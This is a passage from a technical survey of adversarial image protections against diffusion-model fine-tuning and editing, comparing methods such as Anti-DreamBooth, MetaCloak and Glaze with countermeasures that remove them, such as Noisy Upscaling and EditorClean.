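1. Fine-tune the generator fully on a few clean photos of the person. These need not be the photos that the owner will publish.
2. Freeze the resulting weights.
3. Run PGD on each photo to raise the frozen model's denoising loss.

This surrogate is frozen, but at weights close to where an operator with clean photos would end up, which may be a better guess than $\theta_0$. The second method, ASPL, alternates between training and perturbing, starting from the original weights:

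1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on clean photos of the person.
2. Hold the copy fixed and take PGD steps on the photos to be published, raising the copy's denoising loss.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos, then return to step 1.

Le and colleagues tested both on 50 people from each of two face collections, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both surrogate and target. The first number in each cell is the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face, and the second is how closely the detected faces matched the person. A high first number and a low second number indicate strong protection.

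| Method | VGGFace2, training prompt | VGGFace2, new prompt | CelebA-HQ, training prompt | CelebA-HQ, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.07 / 0.63 | 0.21 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.44 |
| FSMG (fixed) | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.36 |
| ASPL (alternating) | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.39 |

Le and colleagues conclude that ASPL is better than FSMG and use only ASPL in their later experiments. ASPL is better on VGGFace2, where it hides the face more often. But on CelebA-HQ, FSMG, which uses a fixed surrogate, does slightly better on all four metrics, so the case for ASPL is weaker than their conclusion suggests. ASPL also took five minutes per run, compared with two for FSMG.

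Both methods have targeted versions, which pull every photo toward the same target picture. Le and colleagues expected this to prevent the cancellation seen in the one-weight example, but the targeted versions gave little protection. With the training prompt on VGGFace2, the match was 0.58 for targeted FSMG and 0.57 for targeted ASPL, not far below the 0.63 without protection.

Changing the model version weakened the protection only slightly. Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave a match of 0.31 on version 2.1, about the same as those made on 2.1 itself. Perturbations made on an ensemble of versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 lowered the match on 2.1 to 0.27, though that ensemble includes 2.1. On version 2.0, which is not in the ensemble, the match was 0.27 with perturbations made on 1.4 alone and 0.24 with those made on the ensemble.

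Clean photos weakened the protection much more. If the operator had one clean photo among the four, the match rose from 0.33 to 0.43. With two it rose to 0.53, which undid about two-thirds of the protection on this measure. Le and colleagues still call the defence effective at that point, which seems generous if the owner has older, unprotected pictures online.

### MetaCloak: a pool of surrogates

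Liu and colleagues object that ASPL's copy trains on clean photos just before each update, while a real operator trains on protected ones. They also argue that a perturbation made along one training run may overfit to that run. MetaCloak uses several surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning:

1. Prepare five surrogates by fine-tuning the generator on the clean photos for different numbers of steps, spread over a full run.
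2. Sample a surrogate from the pool, copy it and train the copy on the currently protected photos for $K$ steps.
3. Apply a random transformation to the photos and compute the copy's denoising loss.
4. Update the perturbation to raise this loss, and train the sampled surrogate one step further on the protected photos.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 4,000 times in the default settings.

Step 2 is a look-ahead that shows how the current perturbation will affect the weights a little later. By default, $K$ is 1 and each update uses one surrogate. Liu and colleagues also use a first-order approximation, which ignores how the copy's weights depend on the perturbation. MetaCloak and ASPL therefore leave out the same derivative as the frozen methods, but they compute the gradient with respect to the picture at a different set of weights.

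In the main experiment, the perturbation budget was 11/255 and the operator blurred and cropped the photos before training. The table gives the face detector's average confidence and the identity match on VGGFace2. Lower values of both indicate stronger protection. The first protected row is ASPL, and the next rows add MetaCloak's two components to it.

| Method | Face confidence | Identity match |
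|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.903 | 0.435 |
| ASPL | 0.879 | 0.193 |
| With the surrogate pool | 0.787 | 0.056 |
| With random transformations | 0.515 | 0.072 |
| With both (MetaCloak) | 0.432 | −0.151 |

Most of the fall in face confidence comes from the transformations, which resemble what this operator does to the photos. The pool matters more for identity, where adding it to the transformations lowers the match from 0.072 to −0.151. Comparing MetaCloak with ASPL alone would make much of the transformations' effect appear to come from the pool.

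Liu and colleagues also uploaded protected photos to Replicate, an online training service whose processing they did not control. With full fine-tuning, face confidence fell from 98.9% to 21.8%. Protection was weaker when the service used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model with fewer trainable weights overfits less to the perturbation.

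### What freezing costs

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, by Park, Kang and Ahn, compares frozen and alternating methods. The surrogate and the target are both Stable Diffusion 1.5, the budget is 12/255, and the operator fine-tunes with LoRA on four photos of each of 20 people or four paintings by each of 20 artists. Lower scores mean that the fine-tuned model reproduces the face or style less well. ACE and CAAT are also alternating methods. ACE trains a LoRA between rounds of PGD, and CAAT updates only the keys and values in the cross-attention layers.

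| Method | Surrogate's weights | Faces | Paintings | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | 0.443 | 0.379 | – |
| Encoder attack | Fixed | 0.151 | 0.254 | 4 |
| AdvDM | Fixed | 0.345 | 0.359 | 11 |
| CAAT | Partly updated | 0.346 | 0.351 | 30 |
| ACE | Updated through LoRA | 0.185 | 0.329 | 34 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (ASPL) | Updated | 0.311 | 0.324 | 92 |
| MetaCloak | Pool, updated | 0.331 | 0.330 | 1,667 |

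AdvDM and ASPL raise the same denoising loss, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of freezing the model. ASPL's scores are 0.034 lower on faces and 0.035 lower on paintings. This gain is modest given that ASPL takes eight times the computation, and some of it may come from ASPL using more PGD steps.

Park, Kang and Ahn also ran ACE's objective with the weights frozen, on ten people and ten artists. The frozen version scored 0.255 on faces and 0.311 on paintings, while the alternating version scored 0.224 and 0.323 on the same subjects. Alternating helped with the faces but made no useful difference to the paintings.

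The choice of loss matters far more. The encoder attack uses a fixed model and takes the least time, yet it protects better than every alternating method in the table. A likely reason is that this operator, like most who fine-tune a latent diffusion model, trains the denoiser and leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the denoiser trains on the shifted latents throughout. In this experiment the encoder attack also moved every image toward the same target, which makes the shifts less likely to cancel out.

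These results come from one light fine-tuning recipe, which runs for 300 steps and keeps the text encoder fixed. Full fine-tuning may move the weights further, which could make perturbations optimised against a frozen model less effective. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze's protection was sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning script.

### Training poisons from a fixed classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) give the clearest evidence that perturbations optimised against a fixed model can be enough to spoil training. They made ordinary adversarial examples against an already trained classifier and released them with their original labels. A classifier trained on these images failed on natural ones. The method also outperformed earlier methods designed specifically to spoil training data.

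Fowl and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbations contain useful information about the wrong class. Suppose a perturbation adds faint patterns that classifiers associate with cats to a photo labelled "dog". A new classifier trained on many such photos learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog", and then misclassifies real cats and dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the pictures to match their perturbations, the same data became useful for training. This agrees with the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

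On this account, the perturbation only has to contain patterns that a model will pick up while it trains, and doesn't have to fool the final weights. Such patterns can be more a property of the data than of one set of weights. An image generator has no class labels, but the word "sks" has a similar role. If every photo of the person contains the same odd pattern, the generator may learn it as part of what "sks" means.

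Error-minimising noise works in the opposite direction. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes perturbations that make the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \min_{\theta} \; \sum_i J(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

A classifier can then predict the labels from the noise, so training teaches it little about what the pictures show. The protector finds this noise by alternating between training a surrogate and adjusting $\delta$. A frozen surrogate would suit this objective badly, because the easiest way to lower a trained classifier's loss on a picture of a dog is probably to add more of the patterns it already associates with dogs, and those patterns could help a later model learn.

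The small training loss is also a weakness. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), an operator who uses adversarial training can still find changes to the protected pictures that raise the loss considerably, so the model has something to learn again. The remedy proposed there adds the operator's own perturbation $\rho$ to the problem and minimises the loss after the worst such change:

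$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{\delta} \; \max_{\rho} \; \sum_i J(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + \rho_i, y_i).$$

### Learners that start from pretrained weights

Researchers have mostly tested these training poisons on classifiers that start from random weights, but operators usually start from a pretrained model. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) compares the two cases at a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on protected CIFAR-100 images, which are small photographs in 100 classes. In the last column, the operator starts from weights pretrained on another image set, Tiny-ImageNet, and keeps the earliest layers fixed. Lower accuracy means stronger protection.

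| Method | How the protector makes the perturbation | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | Alternates with training a surrogate | 7.42% | 56.51% |
| NTGA | Uses a mathematical approximation of training | 4.87% | 42.76% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Alternates with adversarial training | 11.33% | 32.88% |
| SSC | Alternates, and matches early features to a frozen reference | 5.58% | 15.24% |

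Error-minimising noise and NTGA nearly stop a classifier from learning when it starts from random weights, but when it starts from pretrained weights, accuracy rises to 56.51% and 42.76% respectively. Neither method uses a frozen classifier. Wang, Ni and colleagues cite Fowl and colleagues' method, which makes adversarial poisons on a frozen model, but do not test it, so the two figures are not direct evidence about such poisons.

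Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed early layers, which respond mainly to the broad structure of natural images. The perturbations consist mostly of finer patterns, so little of the perturbation reaches the layers that are still learning. In the early stages of the network, the features of clean and protected images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Accuracy depends heavily on which layers the operator fixes. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, accuracy under NTGA was 67.12% with the first two blocks fixed but 14.57% with the last two fixed.

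The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing layers, because in the comparison of frozen layers, the column for a model with none frozen repeats the figures for random weights. Training every layer from pretrained weights would be a closer test of DreamBooth, which updates the whole denoiser.

Optimising the perturbation against pretrained weights helps if the operator fine-tunes from the same weights. Accuracy was about 28% when the operator started from the same ImageNet weights as the protector's surrogate, and 45% or more with other pretrained weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues designed SSC to depend less on particular weights, and it gives the lowest accuracy in the last column. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list BAIT, another recent method that addresses the same problem.

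### HAAD: updating only the middle of the denoiser

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAAD, which freezes all of the surrogate except the middle block of the U-Net. Other researchers have linked that block's features to high-level content such as facial appearance. At every step, HAAD computes the denoising loss once, then changes the block's weights to lower the loss and the image to raise it. A variant, HAAD-KV, updates only the cross-attention keys and values in that block, which reduces the trainable weights from 97 million to 5 million.

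The smaller set worked slightly better. At a budget of 4/255, against an operator using DreamBooth with LoRA, the identity match was 0.690 without protection, 0.555 with CAAT, 0.518 with HAAD and 0.508 with HAAD-KV. These are clear improvements at a strict budget, but a detector still found a face in at least 90% of the pictures, so many owners would probably not feel protected.

Xu and colleagues tested how well HAAD perturbations transfer between Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, using a score that rises as the generated pictures get worse. Perturbations made on version 1.5 raised the score from 18.9 to 29.3 on version 1.4, from 21.3 to 29.1 on 1.5 and from 19.2 to 30.6 on 2.1. In five of the six transfers between versions, the perturbation raised the score more than one made on the target version. It is hard to see why a mismatch should help, so these differences are probably noise. The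 score measures picture quality, which can fall while the person stays recognisable.

They also tested perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer instead of a U-Net. They saw damage to faces and artworks in the example pictures but reported no scores, and describe the results as not yet conclusive.

### An error direction that survives fine-tuning

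Park, Kang and Ahn keep the whole surrogate frozen and change the loss instead. With $r = \epsilon_\theta - \eta$ as the denoiser's error, the gradient that drives fine-tuning is

$$\nabla_\theta \|r\|_2^2 = 2 J_\theta^T r,$$

where $J_\theta$ describes how the prediction changes with each trainable weight. $J_\theta$ depends on whether the operator trains a LoRA or the full denoiser. At the original weights, $r$ is the same in both cases, so a protector can shape it without knowing the operator's choice. This is exact only for the first training step, since $r$ changes once the weights move.

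Their loss is the projection loss from the budget experiment, whose full name is target residual projection (TRP). It pushes a protected picture's error $r_p$ along the target picture's error $r_t$:

$$L_{\text{TRP}} = -\frac{\langle r_p, r_t \rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}.$$

The idea, which builds on earlier work on ACE, is that fine-tuning teaches the model to correct the errors on its training pictures. If the errors all point the same way, the correction becomes a consistent bias in every generated picture, as happened in the one-weight example when both photos moved up.

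Park, Kang and Ahn compared five losses in the same PGD loop on a frozen surrogate. The second column gives the average size of $r_p$ on the protected faces before fine-tuning.

| Loss | Size of error | Faces | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Raise the error in any direction (AdvDM) | 57.4 | 0.346 | 0.383 |
| Match the target's latent (ACE) | 48.5 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
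| Project onto the latent's direction | 51.4 | 0.247 | 0.307 |
| Match the target's error | 33.2 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| Project onto the target's error (TRP) | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |

AdvDM produces the largest error on the frozen model but the weakest protection for paintings, so a protector cannot judge a perturbation by the size of that error. After fine-tuning, the error on TRP's protected faces still had a cosine of 0.37 with the target's error, compared with zero under AdvDM's loss. The error's direction isn't a sufficient measure either, since matching the target's error gave a cosine of 0.39 but far less protection. The targeted versions of Anti-DreamBooth may have failed for a similar reason, because they also pull the model's output toward a target instead of rewarding any movement in its direction.

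PDM, the learned protector from the same work, first learns to imitate 10,000 perturbations that PGD found with the TRP loss. It then trains further on the TRP loss, computed after a random operation such as compression or resizing. The table shows the scores when Park, Kang and Ahn remove one part and the operator does not process the pictures. Lower scores again mean stronger protection.

| Version | Identity match, faces | Style match, paintings |
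|---|---|---|
| Full PDM | 0.118 | 0.145 |
| Without the second training stage | 0.171 | 0.270 |
| Without imitation first | 0.175 | 0.310 |
| Without random operations | 0.136 | 0.173 |
| One forward pass instead of 50 steps | 0.138 | 0.228 |
| One universal pattern | 0.222 | 0.356 |
| PGD with the TRP loss, for comparison | 0.128 | 0.157 |

The random operations help even when the operator doesn't use any, which is surprising. Park, Kang and Ahn suspect that the operations work like data augmentation: a perturbation that has to survive small changes to the picture may also survive the change in weights during fine-tuning. They did not test this directly, for example by measuring protection at several points in the operator's training run. The conjecture can explain only part of the resistance to fine-tuning, because PGD (last row) used no random operations and still protected almost as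 well as the full PDM. Most of the resistance therefore seems to come from the loss.

The advantage carried over to Stable Diffusion 2.1, where PDM lowered the face score from 0.454 to 0.076. On SDXL, a larger model with a different image encoder, text encoders and denoiser, PDM lowered the score only from 0.662 to 0.461, and the other five methods tested all produced higher scores than unprotected pictures did. Even PDM's result would not reassure an owner, because SDXL fine-tuned on protected photos still scored higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did with unprotected photos of the same ten people (0.406).

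## When the other side adapts: countermeasures and perturbations built to survive them

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (2021), which examines Fawkes and LowKey, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made the basic case against relying on protective perturbations. As Hönig and colleagues recount it, the operator collects the photos first and chooses a training method later, when nobody can change the perturbations. Uploading a better-protected copy may not help, because an internet archive can still hold the old one.

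The operator can wait for a new recogniser. One that appears years later may respond to quite different patterns from the protector's surrogate, and the operator can use it without knowing anything about the perturbation. An operator who doesn't want to wait can train a recogniser to resist the perturbation. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the operator can run them on photos of people whose names it already knows, then train the recogniser to give the right name with and without the perturbation. The size limit makes this easier because it keeps every protected face close to the original.

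A small, fixed perturbation is also vulnerable to processing before the picture reaches the model:

- Routine re-encoding, such as compression or resizing, discards detail that people rarely notice. The perturbation has to hide in much the same detail.
- Reconstruction by another generative model replaces the picture with a similar one that fits what the model has learned about ordinary pictures. The unprotected original is always nearby.
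- Learned removal uses a network trained to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. This works best when a protection tool leaves similar patterns in every picture.

### Copying an artist's style from protected work

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images and generated pictures for ten prompts. Five people compared each picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model fine-tuned on protected images, so 50% means the judges had no overall preference and the protection did not work.

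As a baseline, the operator trained directly on the protected art. The four countermeasures were adding random noise, DiffPure, Noisy Upscaling and IMPRESS++. DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then applies an upscaling model trained on noisy pictures. IMPRESS++ is more complex and needs access to the generator's internals. Each cell below gives the success rate for image quality, then for style.

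| What the operator does | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains directly on protected art | 12% / 22% | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% |
| Adds noise | 21% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% |
| DiffPure | 27% / 31% | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32% / 29% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45% / 44% | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% |

Noisy Upscaling undid most of the protection from all three tools. Noise alone did much less, which fits the linear model, where random shifts mostly cancel. With equal weights and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, noise three times as strong as the perturbation would move the score only about 1/300 as far. Noise works better when followed by a model trained to clean noisy pictures, because that model can remove much of the perturbation along with the noise.

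Glaze lost part of its effect even when the operator used no countermeasure. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a success rate of at most 10% for training on protected art. They measured 22% for quality and 31% for style with an ordinary fine-tuning script. Glaze's makers had used a different library, model and settings, and their script also copied styles less well from unprotected art. A weak copying method can therefore make a protection look stronger than it is.

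The makers of Glaze had criticised the evaluation of IMPRESS, the method IMPRESS++ builds on, for relying on automated scores instead of human judges. They also objected that IMPRESS worked poorly for artists who were not well represented in the generator's training data. Hönig and colleagues accepted the first objection and used human judges. On the second, they found that Noisy Upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

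The results behind these averages varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, Noisy Upscaling had a success rate of only 12% for quality and 30% for style on one contemporary artist's work. Hönig and colleagues found that countermeasures did worst for artists whose work the generator copied badly even without protection. Artists have no easy way to find out whether this applies to their own style.

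They also let the operator use the best of the four countermeasures for each prompt, which raised the success rates to between 51% and 62%. But the same five votes both chose the winner and scored it, so these rates do not show that protected art gives better copies than unprotected art. If all four countermeasures matched the baseline and every vote were a coin toss, this procedure would give about 72%.

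Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist appeared after the user study. In examples from one artist, both left visible perturbations, and Noisy Upscaling still worked against them. Glaze 2.1 then targeted the countermeasures in the study. Hönig and colleagues say it protects against those methods, but they give no user-study scores for it and note that later methods could be designed to bypass it.

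### Learning to subtract the perturbation

LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes advantage of regularities in what a protection tool produces. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. The network learns to ignore what the picture shows and to output only an estimate $\hat{\delta}$ of the perturbation. LightShed then measures how varied the values in $\hat{\delta}$ are. An untreated picture should give an almost empty estimate, so a varied one suggests protection. In that case the operator subtracts it:

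$$x_{\text{clean}} = \tilde{x} - \hat{\delta}.$$

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations* describes the reconstructions as accurate for several families of protection, including Glaze, and for combinations of them. Like the retrained face recogniser, LightShed depends on access to the protection tool, which its operator uses to make pairs of clean and protected pictures for training. A new version of the tool may therefore require new training. Keeping the tool secret would make it safer from this countermeasure, but then it could not be offered for any artist to download.

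LightShed did badly in a later test by another team. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) cleaned pictures of cats with the trained version that LightShed's developers supply for Mist, then had a generator learn the subject from the cleaned pictures. Participants preferred the images generated after learning from unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. The reason is unclear, but a removal network may work less well on pictures prepared differently from its training data.

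### Asking an ordinary image model to clean the picture

Pleimling and colleagues found that the operator may not need a special removal tool. They used a short written prompt to ask general-purpose image models to clean protected pictures, without adapting the models to any protection. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, but four of these are watermarks or tracing marks, which only have to remain detectable. The other two, UnGANable and Mist, try to make a model fail.

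UnGANable protects faces from editors based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Such an editor first searches for an internal code that reproduces the face, and UnGANable is designed to make that search fail. Pleimling and colleagues started with photos on which it had worked, so the reproduced face matched the right person 0% of the time. Cleaning the photos with Stable Diffusion 3 raised the rate to 78%. Ordinary smoothing raised it to 63%, so most of UnGANable's weakness can be exploited without a modern generator.

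Newer models generally removed more of the perturbation. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieved 63% in the same test, no better than smoothing. A protected photo can therefore become easier to clean as newer models are released, even if no one targets its particular perturbation.

Pleimling and colleagues tested Mist by fine-tuning an image generator on 19 paintings by Van Gogh. When they trained it directly on the protected paintings, an automated classifier included his style in its top three predictions for 1% of the generated images. Cleaning the paintings first with INSIGHT, a specialised method, raised this to 48%, and cleaning them with FLUX raised it to 75%. Their conclusion that the attack makes Mist ineffective seems too strong, because the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% of the images, and the main results include no score for unprotected paintings to show how high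 that figure could be.

Pleimling and colleagues ran two small user studies with the cats, with 15 and six participants. When GPT-4o did the cleaning, participants judged more than 80% of the resulting images to be more suitable as cat pictures than images learned from unprotected photos. However, they found no significant difference in quality between images learned from unprotected photos and those learned from uncleaned Mist-protected photos. Either Mist had little effect in this test or the study was too small to measure it. A convincing cat is also easier to produce than a convincing picture of one particular person, because the model can invent details that the original lacked.

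### How failed transfer can erase the protection

If a perturbation fails to transfer to a new classifier, the classifier labels the protected file correctly and leaves it unchanged. But an image generator produces a new file. Zhao and colleagues argue that a generator the perturbation doesn't disturb can remove the protection while rebuilding the picture. The operator can then give the rebuilt picture to any editor, including the one the protector used as the surrogate.

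To first order, the output of a generator $R$ that rebuilds the protected picture is

$$R(x+\delta) \approx R(x) + J_R\,\delta,$$

where the Jacobian $J_R$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. If $R$ hardly responds to the perturbation, $J_R\,\delta$ is close to zero. The result is then almost the same as it would have been for the unprotected original, and so is every later edit.

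This doesn't happen every time transfer fails. A program that copies its input unchanged is not disturbed by the perturbation, but its output still contains all of it. The same is true of a masked editor in the regions it leaves alone. The operator benefits only if $R$ reproduces what the picture shows without copying the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues built such a purifier, EditorClean, from FLUX, a diffusion transformer. They trained it on ordinary photographs with added noise, without any protected pictures. The six protections they tested all used Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting, which has a U-Net, as their surrogate. The table gives the PSNR between edits of the protected and unprotected pictures over 2,100 editing tasks, with the surrogate as the editor. Higher values mean the operator got closer to the edit of the unprotected picture.

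| Protection | 16/255, no removal | 16/255, EditorClean | 8/255, no removal | 8/255, EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 18.53 | 17.29 | 19.39 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 19.35 | 15.71 | 19.68 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 19.32 | 16.38 | 19.43 |
| Encoder attack | 14.66 | 17.52 | 16.07 | 19.38 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 17.87 | 16.13 | 19.39 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 19.14 | 17.33 | 19.42 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the gain as 3–6 dB, but the table gives 2.8 to 5.5 dB for the larger budget, 16/255. Unprotected pictures that also went through EditorClean are a more informative comparison, and their edits scored 19.58 dB. At 16/255, edits of the protected pictures score 0.2 to 2.1 dB lower than this, so the encoder attack and Mist keep some of their effect. At 8/255, all six scores are within 0.2 dB of it, and almost none of the measured protection remains.

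The same control shows that GridPure, an older method that cleans a picture in overlapping patches, removed most of the protection but also damaged the picture. At 16/255, protected pictures scored only 16.1 to 16.6 dB after GridPure, but unprotected pictures also scored only 16.6 dB, so the low scores came mostly from GridPure's damage rather than from surviving protection. IMPRESS failed in this test, leaving unprotected pictures at 20.8 dB and protected ones between 13.7 and 15.9 dB.

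A countermeasure that changes the picture less can be the better choice for the operator. Against DiffusionGuard at 8/255, compression alone gave 20.3 dB, compared with 19.4 dB for EditorClean, because EditorClean changes more of the picture itself.

EditorClean also made protected pictures usable for fine-tuning again. When Zhao and colleagues trained DreamBooth on pictures protected by the encoder attack, 24% of the generated images showed the right kind of subject. After cleaning, 61% did, compared with 59% for unprotected pictures.

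These results are consistent with failed transfer but don't establish it as the cause. Zhao and colleagues trained EditorClean to remove noise and added noise before using it, so it might remove many small patterns whether or not they transfer to FLUX. A more direct test would check whether the surrogate could freely edit a picture after a mismatched model had made an ordinary edit to it. Zhao and colleagues also report successful edits of protected pictures in five other editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, but they support this with example pictures instead of scores.

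They also tested three protections made on Step1X-Edit, another diffusion transformer, using the same model as the editor. EditorClean raised PSNR from 17.7–20.1 dB to 22.6–23.0 dB, so its ability to remove protections does not depend on moving from a U-Net to a transformer. However, even without cleaning, edits of the protected pictures matched their instructions at least as well as edits of unprotected pictures did, so the operator may not have needed EditorClean to get a usable result.

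### Averaging over transformations

Protectors can prepare for known kinds of processing by applying random operations before each gradient calculation, as MetaCloak does. This can help when the operator uses similar operations.

JPEG compression is hard to include in the optimisation because it uses rounding, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere. It rewrites each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 43 becomes 2.15, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 40. A perturbation that adds 4 gives 2.35, which also rounds to 2, so the perturbation disappears. One that adds 8 gives 2.55, which rounds to 3 and decodes to 60, so the change grows from 8 to 20. The protector has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation or arrange the calculation to avoid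 it.

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight protections on 100 portraits to see whether they survive compression followed by resizing, which is close to what happens when people share screenshots. The table compares outputs for protected and unprotected portraits, and a higher PSNR again means weaker protection.

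| Protection | What the operator does | PSNR before processing | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | Changes facial attributes with a GAN | 12.93 | 27.37 |
| Anti-Forgery | Changes facial attributes with a GAN | 23.94 | 28.25 |
| FaceLock | Edits with a diffusion model | 16.57 | 17.33 |
| FaceShield | Edits with a diffusion model | 21.78 | 22.20 |
| AdvDM variant | Makes the portrait talk | 15.98 | 22.63 |
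| Mist | Makes the portrait talk | 18.39 | 21.77 |
| PhotoGuard | Makes the portrait talk | 18.25 | 21.85 |
| Silencer-I | Makes the portrait talk | 19.42 | 22.57 |

DF-RAP's developers designed it to withstand the compression that social networks apply. Sun and colleagues found it relatively robust to compression alone, but it lost almost all its effect when they also resized the picture. Preparing a perturbation for each operation separately does not prepare it for sequences of operations. Five operations with ten settings each give 50 single operations but 125,000 sequences of three.

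Sun and colleagues conclude that pixel-level protections do not survive such sequences well. Their results support this for six of the eight methods, but the scores for FaceLock and FaceShield barely changed. FaceShield's outputs were already fairly close to the unprotected ones, so it may have had little protection to lose. The main results also don't include unprotected portraits put through the same processing, so the highest possible score for FaceLock is unknown.

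Averaging can also lead the search to the wrong perturbation. Suppose a fine pattern disrupts the edit by 10 points on the original file and by 0 after resizing, while a coarse pattern disrupts it by 4 points in both cases. The averages are 5 and 4, so the search picks the fine pattern. The operator then resizes the file and gets an undisrupted edit. Maximising the worst-case disruption would pick the coarse pattern, but it would protect files that nobody resizes less well.

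### Placing the perturbation in sturdier patterns

*DCT-Shield* changes the rounded numbers inside the JPEG calculation instead of the pixels. In the example above, it could raise the stored number from 2 to 3, which changes the decoded strength from 40 to 60. Recompressing the picture with the same step size gives 3 again, so the change survives. The protector also no longer has to backpropagate through the rounding, because the perturbation is added after it.

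Stronger compression can still remove the change. With a step of 50, strengths of 40 and 60 both round to 1. The argument also holds only if the blocks in the second compression line up with those in the first, which may not be true after resizing or cropping.

The loss uses only the image encoder and makes the latent as small as possible. *DCT-Shield* reports that the resulting perturbation is less visible than four earlier ones at 16/255 and survives compression over a wide range of qualities. The method has no pixel cap, so the evaluation varies the strength of every method and plots protection against visibility, which is fairer than choosing one budget for each. Another version, meant for heavily compressed pictures, changes only brightness because JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution.

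*BlurGuard* (2025) smooths the perturbation, shifting it toward coarser patterns. Its tests cap the perturbation at 16/255 and compare methods by their worst result across countermeasures, since an operator can avoid the ones a method resists. On InstructPix2Pix, BlurGuard had the best worst-case protection on every measure, and its perturbation was about as visible as that of the best competing method. It also remained effective in masked editing with masks the protector had not used. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's own developers, and a countermeasure they did not test could be more effective.

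Watermarks offer some independent evidence that coarse patterns survive cleaning better. After Pleimling and colleagues cleaned pictures with FLUX, they could still detect 88% of the marks from VINE, which uses coarse patterns, compared with 26% of those from PRC, which hides its mark in the latent. But VINE's marks were concentrated near the edges of the picture, so trimming a very thin border reduced detection to 7%.

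There are fewer coarse patterns than fine ones, and they are harder to hide, so a protector who shifts the perturbation toward them would expect it to become somewhat weaker or more visible.

### Why gradients through a purifier are unreliable

A protector who knows the purifier could try to optimise through it. The objective would be the operator's final result after purification:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, L\big(P(x+\delta;\, \eta)\big),$$

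where $P$ is the purifier and $\eta$ is the random noise it adds. If purification takes $K$ steps with Jacobians $J_1, \dots, J_K$, the gradient contains the product $J_K \cdots J_1$. The protector has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every step. Yang and colleagues regard this as impractical for protection against fine-tuning, because the memory for a large image generator comes on top.

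Long products are also unstable. A small change that shrinks by 20% at every step falls to about 1% of its original size after 20 steps, while one that grows by 20% at every step becomes about 38 times as large. Either way, small errors in the calculation or in the protector's copy of the purifier can change the direction of the gradient.

Randomness makes this worse. Suppose the slope for one colour value averages 0.01 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, and PGD uses only the sign. Averaging 100 runs raises this to 84%, but every PGD step then requires 100 passes through the purifier.

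Yang and colleagues observed a related problem in real pictures. Purified versions of the same picture differed from each other far more than the original differed from its protected copy. As they added more noise, the purified versions of clean and protected pictures became harder to tell apart. They therefore advise against trying to make a precise perturbation survive purification unchanged.

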